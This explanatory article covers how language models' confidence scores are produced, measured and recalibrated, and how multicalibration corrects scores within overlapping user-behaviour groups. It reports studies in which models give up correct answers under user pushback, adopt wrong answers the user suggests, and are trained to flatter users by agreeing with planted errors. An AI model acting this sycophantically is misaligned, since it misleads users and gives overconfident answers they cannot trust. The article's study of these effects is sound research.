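# Can multicalibration keep an AI model's confidence trustworthy across different kinds of user behaviour?

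## What is calibrated confidence, and what can an average hide?

A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 representing the probability that an answer is correct. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can supply these scores, and readers can use them to decide which answers to check. The scores are well calibrated if they match how often the answers are correct in the long run, so that 80% of answers with a score of 0.8 are correct. Multicalibration, which grew out of research on fairness in machine learning, requires this within many overlapping groups of answers as well as overall. The groups can be based on topic, demographics or how people talk to the model, such as whether they suggest an answer, dispute the last reply or write in French.

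### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to get a score is to ask for one. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), the prompt shows the model a question and its own answer, then asks, "How confident are you that the proposed answer is correct?" The model must reply with a number from 0 to 100, which the experimenters divide by 100. This method needs only text, which is useful because companies often restrict access to a model's internal probabilities (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, *ConfidenceBench*, 2026). But the number is also generated text, and nothing in the procedure ties it to how often the model is right.

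A confidence score can also come from the model's internal probabilities. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it computes a probability for every possible next token. The answer to a multiple-choice question can be a single letter, so the probability of that letter can serve as the score. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that large models were well calibrated on such questions, provided that the prompt listed the options with their letters.

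Confidence is harder to measure for free-text answers. A model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris" or "It's Paris", and the probability of either string depends on phrasing as well as geography. One common workaround takes the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, so that a long answer does not score low merely for being long, but this still mixes wording with content. Kadavath and colleagues avoided the problem by turning the free answer into a two-way choice. They showed the model its proposed answer, asked whether it was true, and used the probability of the reply "True" as a score called P(True). *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) uses a version that divides the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False".

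The last source is repeated sampling. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to draw perhaps 20 independent answers to the same question and take the fraction that match the answer being scored. Free-text answers also need a rule for what counts as a match. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) used a second model to reduce each sample to a short answer, so that all the replies meaning Paris were counted together, separately from Rome and Berlin. Measured this way, base models, which have learned only to predict text, were remarkably well calibrated. Instruction tuning by reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning before answering each broke this calibration, and chat products generally rely on one or both.

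These sources measure different quantities. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them on 99 trivia questions, using DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. DeepSeek made nine errors and Sonnet made eight. Three further samples all repeated the mistake for four of DeepSeek's errors and two of Sonnet's, so a model can be consistently wrong. The researchers also held each answer fixed and reworded only the request for confidence. Scores moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. The exact figures mean little with so few errors per model, but the study is enough to show that a confidence score is incomplete without a description of the procedure that produced it.

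### A model's own number and a number attached afterwards

A separate system can also read the question and answer and give its own confidence score. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained a fairly small model on records of which past answers from eight language models had been right, then tested it on two of those models' answers to MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. Untrained written confidence differed from actual accuracy by about 16 percentage points on average, and P(True) by 20 to 22. The trained scorer differed by 2 to 3. The comparison was uneven, because the trained scorer had thousands of labelled answers to learn from and the untrained methods had none, but it does show how much a record of past mistakes can help.

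There is little evidence that an answering model has private information about its own uncertainty that helps it predict its correctness better than an outside scorer could. When Xiao and colleagues trained Llama3-70B to predict whether it would answer a question correctly, it did no better than a different model of similar size trained on the same task (77.6% against 78.2%). In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), the pooled judgement of many models predicted a given model's correctness better than that model's own repeated judgement in all but one comparison. Kadavath and colleagues had earlier found a small advantage for self-prediction, so the question may not be settled, but an outside scorer seems to be at little disadvantage.

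Multicalibration is an attached correction of this kind. It takes a score from any of the sources above and returns a revised one without changing the language model. The stated confidence, meaning the number a user sees, may therefore come from the model itself or from a later step. Both can appear together and disagree, because correcting the figure beside an answer does not change a sentence in the answer that reads "I am 95% sure".

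### Measuring the gap

Write X for an interaction and the answer it produced, f(X) for the confidence score, and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 if the answer is correct and Y = 0 if not. Perfect calibration means that, for every score p in use,

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p.

The left side is the share of correct answers among those with score p. It describes a group of answers, because any single answer is either right or wrong.

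Real data rarely contain many answers with exactly the same score, so the usual measure sorts them into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9. The expected calibration error (ECE), in the form that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use, is

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · |accₖ − confₖ|,

where n is the number of answers, nₖ the number in bin k, accₖ the share of those that are correct and confₖ their average score. An ECE of 0.05 means that confidence and accuracy differ by five points on average, with busy bins counting for more.

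Recent models can have a large gap between confidence and accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol put nearly all its answers in the top bin, with an average written confidence of about 98% and an accuracy of about 82%. Anthropic's Fable 5 came close to calibration on the cleaner of the two sets of questions. In a harder test, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open mathematical conjectures it thought it could resolve and forecast its chances. Over 87 valid problems, the average forecast was 0.617, and the model solved nine. The forecasts were too high in every bin, so the ECE of 0.513 is the average forecast minus the success rate.

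ECE has a well-known blind spot. Suppose half of all answers are correct and a system attaches 0.5 to every one of them. Its ECE is zero and its scores are useless. The Brier score catches this. It is the mean squared difference between score and outcome,

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²,

and in a simulation by Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, the constant 0.5 gets a Brier score of 0.25, against 0 for an oracle that knows every outcome. Lower is better. The measure comes from Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, who wanted a way of grading rain forecasts that gave forecasters no reason to hedge or exaggerate. (His version adds up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs to 2 and is twice the modern figure.) A line of algebra shows why it works. If the true chance of a correct answer is q and the score is p, the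 expected penalty is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term does not depend on p, and the first vanishes only at p = q. Honesty is the best policy, literally.

In the standard decomposition, which Detommaso and colleagues give, the Brier score equals the average squared calibration gap plus the variation in outcomes that remains among answers with the same confidence score. A system can therefore improve its Brier score by separating good answers from bad ones more sharply, without becoming better calibrated. Among the 15 models that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested on four-option questions, Brier scores ran from 0.103 to 0.367. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score a model would get by guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence. The most accurate model did not have the best Brier score.

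### Ordinary recalibration

Miscalibrated scores can still carry information. In the conjecture study, about 71% of the time, a problem that the model solved had a higher forecast than one it failed. Recalibration can repair forecasts like these, which rank problems usefully even though their values are unreliable. It requires a calibration set, which is a collection of past interactions that someone has labelled correct or incorrect.

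Histogram binning is the most direct method of recalibration. It sorts the calibration set into bins by score, computes the share of correct answers in each bin, and replaces any new score with the share for its bin. If answers in the 0.9-to-1 bin were right 82% of the time, every future score in that range becomes 0.82. For a model like GPT-5.6-sol, this would remove most of the overconfidence but give nearly every answer the same score. That result is disappointing but legitimate, because a predictor that always gives the overall average is perfectly calibrated, as Gopalan and Hu (2025) observe in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*.

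Platt scaling fits a smooth curve instead. It computes

new score = σ(az + b), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ),

where z is the model's raw output before its conversion to a probability. If only a score p is available, its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), can take the place of z. The method chooses the two constants a and b that make the labelled outcomes most probable. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, for example, a score of 0.98 drops to 0.875, while 0.5 stays where it is. Two constants take far fewer labels to estimate than a separate accuracy for every bin, and a positive a preserves the order of the scores. On the other hand, if the true relation between score and accuracy has some other shape, Platt scaling will not find it. Its smooth output also makes the remaining error hard to measure. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proves that sorting such scores into bins understates their calibration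 error, since overconfident and underconfident scores can cancel within a bin.

Errors can also cancel out between users, and neither method guards against this because both use only the score.

### A thousand answers at 80%

Suppose a system has given 1,000 answers, each with a stated confidence of 80%. For half of them, the user had suggested an answer in the question ("It's Sydney, isn't it?").

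| | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User suggested an answer | 500 | 350 | 70% | 80% | 10 points too high |
| User did not | 500 | 450 | 90% | 80% | 10 points too low |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80% | 80% | none |

Taken together, the answers are perfectly calibrated, and the ECE is zero. Histogram binning puts them all in one bin, where 80% are correct, and returns 0.8. Platt scaling has a single input value and also returns 0.8. But 0.8 is wrong for every user in the table. It implies a 20% chance of error, while the actual chance is 30% for people who suggest an answer and 10% for everyone else.

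The Brier score barely reflects the problem. It is 0.16 when the system shows 0.8 throughout, and it would be 0.15 if the system showed 0.7 to the first half and 0.9 to the second. The difference of 0.01 is the square of the ten-point error (0.1), and a developer comparing two versions of a product could easily mistake it for noise.

The numbers in the table are invented, but published examples have a similar structure. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which every answer has a confidence of 0.8, while accuracy is 0.65 on one set of questions and 0.95 on another. Detommaso and colleagues imagine a score that is too high for academic citations and too low for the capitals of US states. Both examples group answers by the kind of question, whereas the table groups them by something the user did.

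A group is a set of interactions picked out by a yes-or-no rule that the system can apply when it gives the answer, and one interaction may belong to several groups. Multiaccuracy means that average confidence equals average accuracy within every group. Multicalibration means that confidence equals accuracy at every confidence level within every group. Because the table has only one confidence level, both conditions require changing the confidence to 0.7 for the first group and 0.9 for the second.

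A user-behaviour group is defined by a rule about the form of the user's input. The rule can concern the wording (terse or rambling, plain or negated), the language of the message, or the turn number. It can also concern whether the user suggests an answer, how much certainty they express (from "no idea" to "I'm positive"), or whether they challenge an answer ("That's wrong, check again"). These features can overlap, as when a user disputes an answer in Spanish on the fourth turn. None of them changes the correct answer to a factual question, and software can check for all of them before the reply appears. "The user suggests a wrong answer" does not define such a group, because applying that rule would require knowing the right answer.

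## Does the way a user asks or replies change how reliable the confidence is?

When a user disputes an answer, suggests one or asks again, the message can change the answer the model gives, the confidence score attached to it, or both. Whether calibration suffers depends on how the two changes compare. For a group of interactions, let

gap = average confidence − accuracy,

so that a positive gap means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. Suppose a model starts with 80% accuracy and an average confidence of 0.8. If pushback takes 20 points off both, the answers are worse but the gap is still zero, and the lower number correctly warns the user. If only accuracy falls, the gap becomes 20 points. If only confidence falls, it becomes −20.

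Most of the evidence comes from small open models, which anyone can download and run. Model size is usually given in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so a 7B model has 7 billion parameters. A few experiments include commercial models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, but newer releases have overtaken those too.

### Rewording the request

Small changes in wording have little effect on most confidence scores. Xia and colleagues tested ten ways of computing a score on eleven models (GPT-4o and open models of 7B to 123B parameters). They kept each question the same but worded the instruction around it in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". When the answer's meaning stayed the same, they measured how much its score varied. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the average standard deviation ranged from about 1 point for the steadiest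 methods, which included written confidence, to 11 for the least steady.

A confidence score can be stable and still be badly calibrated. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, written confidence varied by only about 2 points between instructions, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.61.

The scores also stayed too steady when an answer's meaning changed. The researchers drew ten answers to each question and measured sensitivity as the average difference in score between answers that disagree, minus the average difference between answers that agree. Written confidence had a sensitivity of 0.03 on SciQ and 0.07 on PopQA. P(True) did better, at 0.18 and 0.25. One method scored zero on both sets because it uses the model's internal state at the end of the question, before the model answers.

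A simulation in the same work shows how such a score can pass the usual tests. It has 100,000 questions, each with a difficulty d drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and ten answers per question, each correct with probability 1 − d. One estimator ignores the answers and always returns 1 − d, so it gives right and wrong answers to the same question the same score. It still has an ECE of 0.01 and a Brier score of 0.17, matching the average of d(1 − d) over all difficulties, which is 1/6. Its AUROC is 0.83. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.)

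In the simulation this does not harm calibration, since all ten answers to a question are equally likely to be right. That assumption does not hold in conversation. If a user talks a model from a correct answer into a wrong one, a score that depends only on the question does not change, so the gap between confidence and accuracy grows by as much as accuracy falls.

Xia and colleagues tested only mild rewording of the instruction and left the question unchanged, so their result is weak evidence about users who phrase the question itself oddly. Larger changes to the surrounding text can change some scores a lot. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models of 7B to 9B parameters on four sets of questions. They fixed each answer and its correctness label, then computed the probability of the answer's tokens after different prompts. The average score was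 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which also asked for a confidence figure.

The answers were identical, so accuracy could not change. But the confidence scores went from underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset to overconfident in all 20. The scores also ranked the answers differently, and average AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. The effect appeared in models of up to 72B parameters too. When Kim and Kang fitted a recalibration to scores from one prompt, it did not carry over to scores from the other. Anyone building a calibration set therefore has to compute the scores under the prompt that real users will get.

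Written confidence also depends on how an answer is worded. TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, lists several accepted versions of each answer. When Kim and Kang supplied a correct answer in its main form instead of the first listed alternative, the models' written confidence rose by 11 points. By comparison, confidence was less than 6 points higher for a correct answer than for another model's plausible wrong answer. The main form was also much closer to how the models wrote their own correct answers, so familiarity may explain part of the 11-point rise.

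### An answer from the model or from the user

Each message in a chat model's input carries a label marking it as the user's or the assistant's, and this label alone can change the confidence score. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tests this with multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Each of the four options is placed in turn in either the assistant's message or the user's, and the model is then asked how likely that option is to be correct, using P(True), a percentage or a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high".

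Six open models, from 4B to 70B, were more confident in options presented as their own, by an average of 16 points for P(True), 18 for percentages and 27 for the verbal scale. Expected calibration error (ECE) was higher by 10, 18 and 26 points respectively. The effect varied widely, and for percentages it was under 2 points in Llama 3.1 70B and 35 in Qwen3 30B. GPT-5.2 showed the same tendency, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points.

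Only the models' confidence changes here, because moving an option from one message to another cannot make it true. However, the design exaggerates how overconfident a chat product would look. Exactly one option in four is correct, so the models rated three wrong answers for every right one, including many they would never have chosen. Depending on the method, their average confidence was between 50% and 79% when the option was presented as their own answer, and between 34% and 61% when it was in the user's message. Both are too high for an accuracy of 25%. On three other tests, including school mathematics and free-text questions, the difference still averaged between 8 and 20 points.

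Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence for that answer. They propose showing the model its answer as if the user had written it, then asking for the confidence score. This requires no retraining, and it reduced the error in nearly all their tests. The user message in these tests lists only a question and an answer, without any statement of belief such as "I think it's B", so the results don't show that models discount what users believe.

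### Follow-up messages

A model's earlier answer also affects whether it later changes that answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for each of 2,000 cities. A second message then showed or hid the model's first choice and gave advice attributed to another language model, along with that adviser's accuracy. The experimenters made up the adviser, so they could set both its advice and its accuracy.

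Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first choice and 32.5% of the time when it could not. Some of the changes when the choice was hidden were due to chance, because the experimenters sampled answers at random and the model could not see an earlier answer to match. Gemma never switched when it could see its first choice and the adviser agreed or gave no opinion.

To judge the effect of criticism, the experimenters needed to know how much a sensible reader would move. Bayes' rule supplies the standard. If a model gives its answer probability p and an adviser with accuracy a chooses the other option, the probability should become

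p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a].

Suppose a model answers a two-option question with confidence p = 0.8, and its adviser has accuracy a = 0.7. Under Bayes' rule, disagreement should lower the model's confidence to 0.63, and agreement should raise it to 0.90. That is a drop of 17 points against a rise of 10, so reacting more strongly to criticism can be rational. But Kumaran and colleagues found that contrary advice had too much weight relative to supportive advice even by this standard, and they report similar biases in GPT-4o and o1-preview. Their experiment tests whether confidence responds sensibly to advice from another model, not whether the final confidence matches accuracy.

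Pushback usually combines the user's attitude to the answer with an alternative answer. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separates the two. In its most detailed test, Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 TriviaQA questions, 59.5% of them correctly. Tran then continued each conversation in several ways and compared the second answer with the first. In the table, changes are in percentage points, and the last column is the change in confidence minus the change in accuracy.

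| User's second message | Accuracy afterwards | Change in accuracy | Change in written confidence | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 57.0% | −2.5 | −10 | −7.5 |
| Agrees with the answer | 56.5% | −3 | −10 | −7 |
| Disputes it without an alternative | 30.0% | −29.5 | −16 | +13.5 |
| States a wrong answer | 21.5% | −38 | −14 | +24 |
| Disputes it and states a wrong answer | 44.5% | −15 | −17 | −2 |
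| States the right answer | 83.0% | +23.5 | −8 | −31.5 |
| Disputes it and states the right answer | 84.5% | +25 | −15 | −40 |

Accuracy rose when the user suggested a correct answer and fell when the user suggested a wrong one, while the model's written confidence fell every time. When the user said only "I think that's wrong", accuracy halved, mostly because the model abandoned correct answers, and it corrected few of its errors. Surprisingly, a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy more on its own than when the user also explicitly challenged the model's answer.

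The effect on calibration depends on how well calibrated the model was initially. Qwen was severely underconfident, with an average written confidence of about 0.28, so it looked better calibrated after a wrong suggestion because its accuracy fell closer to its confidence. The same changes in accuracy and confidence would leave a well-calibrated model 24 points overconfident after a wrong suggestion and 40 points underconfident after a correct challenge.

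These two cases belong to the same user-behaviour group, so accuracy in that group depends on how often users are right. Based on the rows without an explicit challenge, accuracy would be about 52% if half the suggestions were right and 71% if four in five were. This assumes that users are no more likely to be right on questions the model tends to answer correctly.

Tran also tested other open models, mostly with 3B to 14B parameters, on several more sets of questions. In every full-size comparison, supplying the right answer repaired at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing. Resistance to wrong answers varied more. When challenged with a wrong answer on TriviaQA, Phi-4 lost 8 correct answers out of 200 questions, while Llama-3-8B lost 56. The fall in written confidence held across all the datasets for Qwen2.5-7B but for no other model family, and Phi-4's written confidence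 rose after each of the four main types of message. A correction fitted to one model's reaction to pushback could therefore make another model's confidence less reliable.

Even for a single model, the result depends on which confidence score one reads. Tran computed four of them for the same Qwen conversations, in which the user disputed an answer and offered a wrong one:

| Score | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
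|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written confidence | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Classifier trained on internal states | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| P(True) | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

User pushback appears to ruin calibration when confidence is measured by token probabilities, but not when it is measured by P(True). P(True) stayed calibrated because it changed with the answers, falling by about 85 points when the user talked the model out of a correct one. Token probabilities are more a measure of how readily the model produces a string, and a string already in the conversation is easy to repeat. Methods such as SyRoUP and the multi-turn calibrator MTCal try to correct confidence for this kind of pressure.

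The apparent improvement in written confidence is misleading. ECE fell after the challenge, but average confidence went from 31 points below accuracy to 34 points below. This can happen because overconfident and underconfident bins both add to ECE but cancel out in the average gap. Qwen was overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others before the challenge, and underconfident at almost all of them afterwards.

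Most follow-up messages are less confrontational. Someone might ask for more detail or for the reasons behind an answer, without disagreeing or offering new evidence. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) tested whether four such neutral requests make Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 more confident as their own earlier replies accumulate. Claude's confidence fell by an average of 3 points, which was statistically significant. The other two models' confidence changed by less than 1 point, which was not significant. On factual questions, confidence did not change for any of the three models. Claude's fall came almost entirely from open-ended questions, where its confidence dropped by 9 points.

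The much larger changes in calibration error are hard to believe. GPT-5.2's ECE over five turns was 0.355, 0.196, 0.484, 0.059 and 0.629, and Harshavardhan reads the last value as a sign that conversation disrupts calibration. But in a control condition, where each repetition of a question began a new chat, Gemini's ECE fell from 0.327 on the first attempt to 0.005 on the second. Gemini had no access to the earlier chat, so a scoring problem is the more likely explanation. The multi-turn test also used only 15 questions per model, and a third of them were open-ended with no single correct answer, which makes ECE nearly meaningless for them. The small shifts in confidence are more credible, and they suggest that neutral follow-ups matter much less than disputes or suggested answers.

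### Stated beliefs and expressions of certainty

Users often give their own opinion before the model answers. A model that then moves towards their view may be sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with the user against the evidence, or it may be responding reasonably, because another person's opinion can be evidence. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, try to tell the two apart by giving a model the same case three times. The first version includes no opinion. In the second, a named stranger believes that a certain outcome is true, and in the third, the user does ("I believe"). The shift between the first two versions estimates what an opinion is worth as evidence, and any further shift in the third counts as sycophancy.

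The cases involved forecasting how a conversation would end, judging whether an action was moral, and judging whether behaviour was acceptable in a given country. The experimenters measured shifts in log-odds. Llama 3.2 3B barely moved when the opinion came from a stranger (−0.08) but moved by 0.62 when it came from the user, enough to turn 50% into 65%. GPT-4o-mini moved by 0.32 for a stranger's opinion and a further 0.08 for the user's. Comparing answers only with and without the user's opinion would have made the whole 0.40 look like sycophancy, although most of it occurred whoever held the opinion. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least, by 0.15 in total, with just under half of that specific to the user.

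Atwell and colleagues also compared each model's probability with the one Bayes' rule gives from the model's own estimates. On this measure, the user's opinion barely changed GPT-4o-mini's average error (−0.012), but that average combines two opposite effects. When the model had already adjusted its probability too much in response to the evidence and the user's belief pushed it further, error rose by 0.097. When it had adjusted too little, the same push reduced error by 0.104, so sycophancy can improve a probability by accident.

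This standard measures coherence, and coherent probabilities can still be badly calibrated. A model that starts from a poor estimate and updates it perfectly may still end up far from the truth. Comparing the user with a stranger is also debatable, because users of a medical or legal service may know much more about their own case than a random named person would, which could justify a larger shift towards their view. Calibrating confidence within the group of users who state a belief avoids the question of motive.

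How sure the user sounds can matter as well. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) added matched pairs of remarks to the same prompt, one favouring a given verdict and the other opposing it. The wording ranged from "I think maybe" to "I'm certain". They compared how often six models chose the verdict under each remark. On moral dilemmas from Reddit, Mistral Large 3 typically chose it about 3.3 times as often when the user favoured it as when the user opposed it. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the ratio was about 1.3.

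The models generally moved further toward the user's view when the user sounded more certain, most consistently when the user phrased the remark as an instruction, but there were exceptions. On contested debate questions, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to move away from the user's view when the user sounded certain. Bhalla and Gligorić could not measure accuracy, because these tasks have no agreed answers, or confidence, because the models gave only one-word verdicts. Their results make expressed certainty a plausible way to group user behaviour, but they don't show that calibration differs between the groups.

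Training a model to agree with users might change how it handles probabilities in general, which would affect its confidence even when no user is applying pressure. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers, penalised it for contradicting them, and gave it a further bonus for sounding certain. On 1,000 ordinary MMLU questions, the trained model's ECE was 0.103, compared with 0.097 for the original, and its accuracy was 54.9%, compared with 55.6%. The difference in ECE was not statistically significant (p = 0.38), so the word "collapse" in the title is much too strong.

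The training may have been too weak. In a check beforehand, the model corrected the planted error in two of three sampled replies, and Sahoo suggests this resistance limited the effect. The test questions also contained no suggestions from a user. A model that had learned to confidently endorse users' mistakes could pass such a test and still be badly overconfident when a user suggested a wrong answer, such as "It's Sydney, isn't it?"

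## What does multicalibration promise, and how does the algorithm work?

Multicalibration began as a fairness condition. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a lender that predicts whether each applicant will repay a loan. Members of one community repay less often than average, and the lender uses the community's true repayment rate as the prediction for every member. Those predictions are calibrated within the community but far too low for the members who are well able to repay.

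Their solution was to require calibration in every group that a simple rule can pick out from the available data, such as any combination of four attributes. The groups need not be defined by protected characteristics such as race or sex, or even consist of people. The same condition applies to a chatbot's confidence scores if interactions replace loan applicants and correct answers replace repaid loans.

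### The definition

For a group g and a score p, let the gap between confidence and accuracy be

gap(p, g) = p − P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p and X is in g).

The calibration error of the group is the average squared gap, weighted by how often each score occurs there:

error(g) = Σₚ P(f(X) = p | X is in g) · gap(p, g)².

Squaring stops overconfidence at one level from cancelling underconfidence at another. Perfect multicalibration means that this error is zero for every group. Real scores never manage that, so Detommaso and colleagues set a tolerance α and require

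P(X is in g) · error(g) < α for every group g.

The first factor is the group's share of all interactions, so the definition allows larger gaps in small groups. With α = 0.001, the typical (root-mean-square) gap can be at most 4.5 points for a group that makes up half of all interactions, but up to 32 points for a group that makes up 1% of them. Anyone who cares about a rare kind of user behaviour therefore needs a much smaller α than the overall figures suggest.

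Hébert-Johnson and colleagues originally used a definition that treats all groups alike. Within each group, the gap at every score must be at most α, except for a fraction α of the group's members. To make this achievable, they assume that every group has a minimum size, and the number of labels needed grows as that minimum shrinks.

### Correcting one slice at a time

Histogram binning needs to correct each bin only once, because no answer is in two bins. Correcting each group once doesn't work when groups overlap. For example, lowering the confidence scores for interactions where the user suggests an answer also changes the average score on follow-up turns, because some interactions belong to both groups.

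The usual algorithm, iterative grouped histogram binning, deals with the overlap by making one correction at a time and then checking everything again. Call the interactions in one group that share one score a slice. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Round all scores to an evenly spaced grid, so that there is a limited number of levels.
2. For every slice, multiply its share of all interactions by its squared gap.
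3. Find the slice with the largest result and change its score to its observed accuracy. This change is called a patch.
4. Round again, and repeat from step 2 until every group is within the tolerance.

It is not obvious that this ever ends, because a patch for one group can create a new error in another. The proof that it does uses the Brier score. Suppose a slice contains a share w of all interactions, its score is v and its accuracy is u. It contributes

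w · [(v − u)² + u(1 − u)]

to the Brier score. The patch sets v equal to u, which removes the first term and leaves the second alone. The Brier score therefore falls by w(v − u)², exactly the quantity that the algorithm maximised in step 2. Interactions outside the slice keep their scores, so nothing offsets the improvement.

The improvements also cannot become arbitrarily small while any group breaks the tolerance. Such a group's weighted error of at least α is spread over roughly 1/α score levels, so patching at least one of those slices would lower the Brier score by about α². The score starts no higher than 1 and cannot fall below zero, so the algorithm must eventually stop. Allowing for small losses from rounding, Detommaso and colleagues give a limit of 4/α² rounds.

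The same argument shows that multicalibration does not conflict with accuracy, at least when the accuracies are known exactly. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that correcting an existing predictor increases its squared error by at most a small amount proportional to α. A correction that changes the predictions a lot must make them more accurate.

### A worked example

Suppose a system gives every answer a score of 0.80. The three groups are all interactions, S (the user suggests an answer) and T (the message is a follow-up turn). S and T divide the interactions into four equally common kinds, with accuracies of 0.95 for neither, 0.85 for T only, 0.75 for S only and 0.65 for both. Overall accuracy is 0.80, so the scores are calibrated on average.

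At the start, accuracy in S is 0.70, ten points below the score. Half of all interactions are in S, so a patch there would improve the Brier score by 0.5 × 0.10² = 0.005. Accuracy in T is 0.75, so a patch there would improve the Brier score by only 0.5 × 0.05² = 0.00125, and the algorithm therefore patches S first.

| Patch | Neither | T only | S only | Both | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
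| Start | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.160000 |
| 1. S at 0.80 becomes 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.155000 |
| 2. Everyone at 0.80 becomes 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.150000 |
| 3. T at 0.90 becomes 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.149375 |
| 4. T at 0.70 becomes 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.148750 |
| 5. Everyone at 0.90 becomes 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.148125 |
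| 6. Everyone at 0.70 becomes 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.147500 |

The first patch creates the error that the second one fixes. Before it, a score of 0.80 was right for everyone on average. Afterwards, only the more reliable half of the answers still have that score, and they are correct 90% of the time. The same thing happens on a smaller scale when patches 3 and 4 take the follow-up turns out of their levels. After six patches all four scores are right, and the Brier score has fallen by 0.0125. (Patches 3 to 6 are worth the same amount, so the algorithm could make some of them in a different order.)

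The finished correction is this list of patches, applied in order to each new interaction. If a user suggests an answer on a follow-up turn, the first patch lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.70, the fourth lowers it to 0.65, and no other patch applies.

The example needs the group "everyone". With only S and T, interactions with neither feature would belong to no group, so no slice would reveal their error. The algorithm would leave them at 0.80, which is 15 points too low, while correcting the other three kinds of interaction.

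The result also depends on the tolerance, α. With α = 0.001, the algorithm would stop after the third patch, with three of the four kinds still off by five points. It makes all six patches only if α is below 0.000625. At α = 0.0005, the theoretical limit is 16 million rounds. This limit proves that the algorithm ends, but it is too loose to estimate how long it takes.

### When a patch fits noise

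The example assumes that the algorithm knows the true accuracy of every slice. In practice, it estimates each accuracy from a calibration set, and small slices give poor estimates. If a slice contains 20 labelled answers and its true accuracy is 80%, the observed accuracy will typically be off by about 9 points, and the algorithm will then change a correct score to a wrong one.

The search for the largest improvement makes this worse, because it favours slices whose estimates happen to be extreme. Suppose a slice is already perfectly calibrated, with accuracy u, and the calibration set contains n answers in total. Because of random variation, patching the slice appears to improve the Brier score by u(1 − u)/n on average, however small the slice is, but worsens the true score by the same average amount. With 1,000 labels and an accuracy of 0.8, this illusory gain averages 0.00016. Among a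 few hundred slices, the largest illusory gain can easily exceed the real gains of 0.000625 in the example.

Every patch lowers the Brier score on the calibration set, even if it doesn't improve predictions on new data. Finer rounding increases the risk of overfitting because it divides the same labels among more slices. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) points out that the amount of data the algorithm needs is sensitive to the choice of grid, because the algorithm treats each score level independently.

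A subtler problem is that the algorithm reuses its data. Earlier patches determine which interactions share a score later, so new checks depend on earlier results from the same data. Standard statistical guarantees assume that the checks were chosen in advance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues address this with a technique from data privacy. Their algorithm proposes a value for a slice and receives the observed accuracy, with some noise added, only if the proposal is clearly wrong. This limits how much it can learn about the quirks of one sample.

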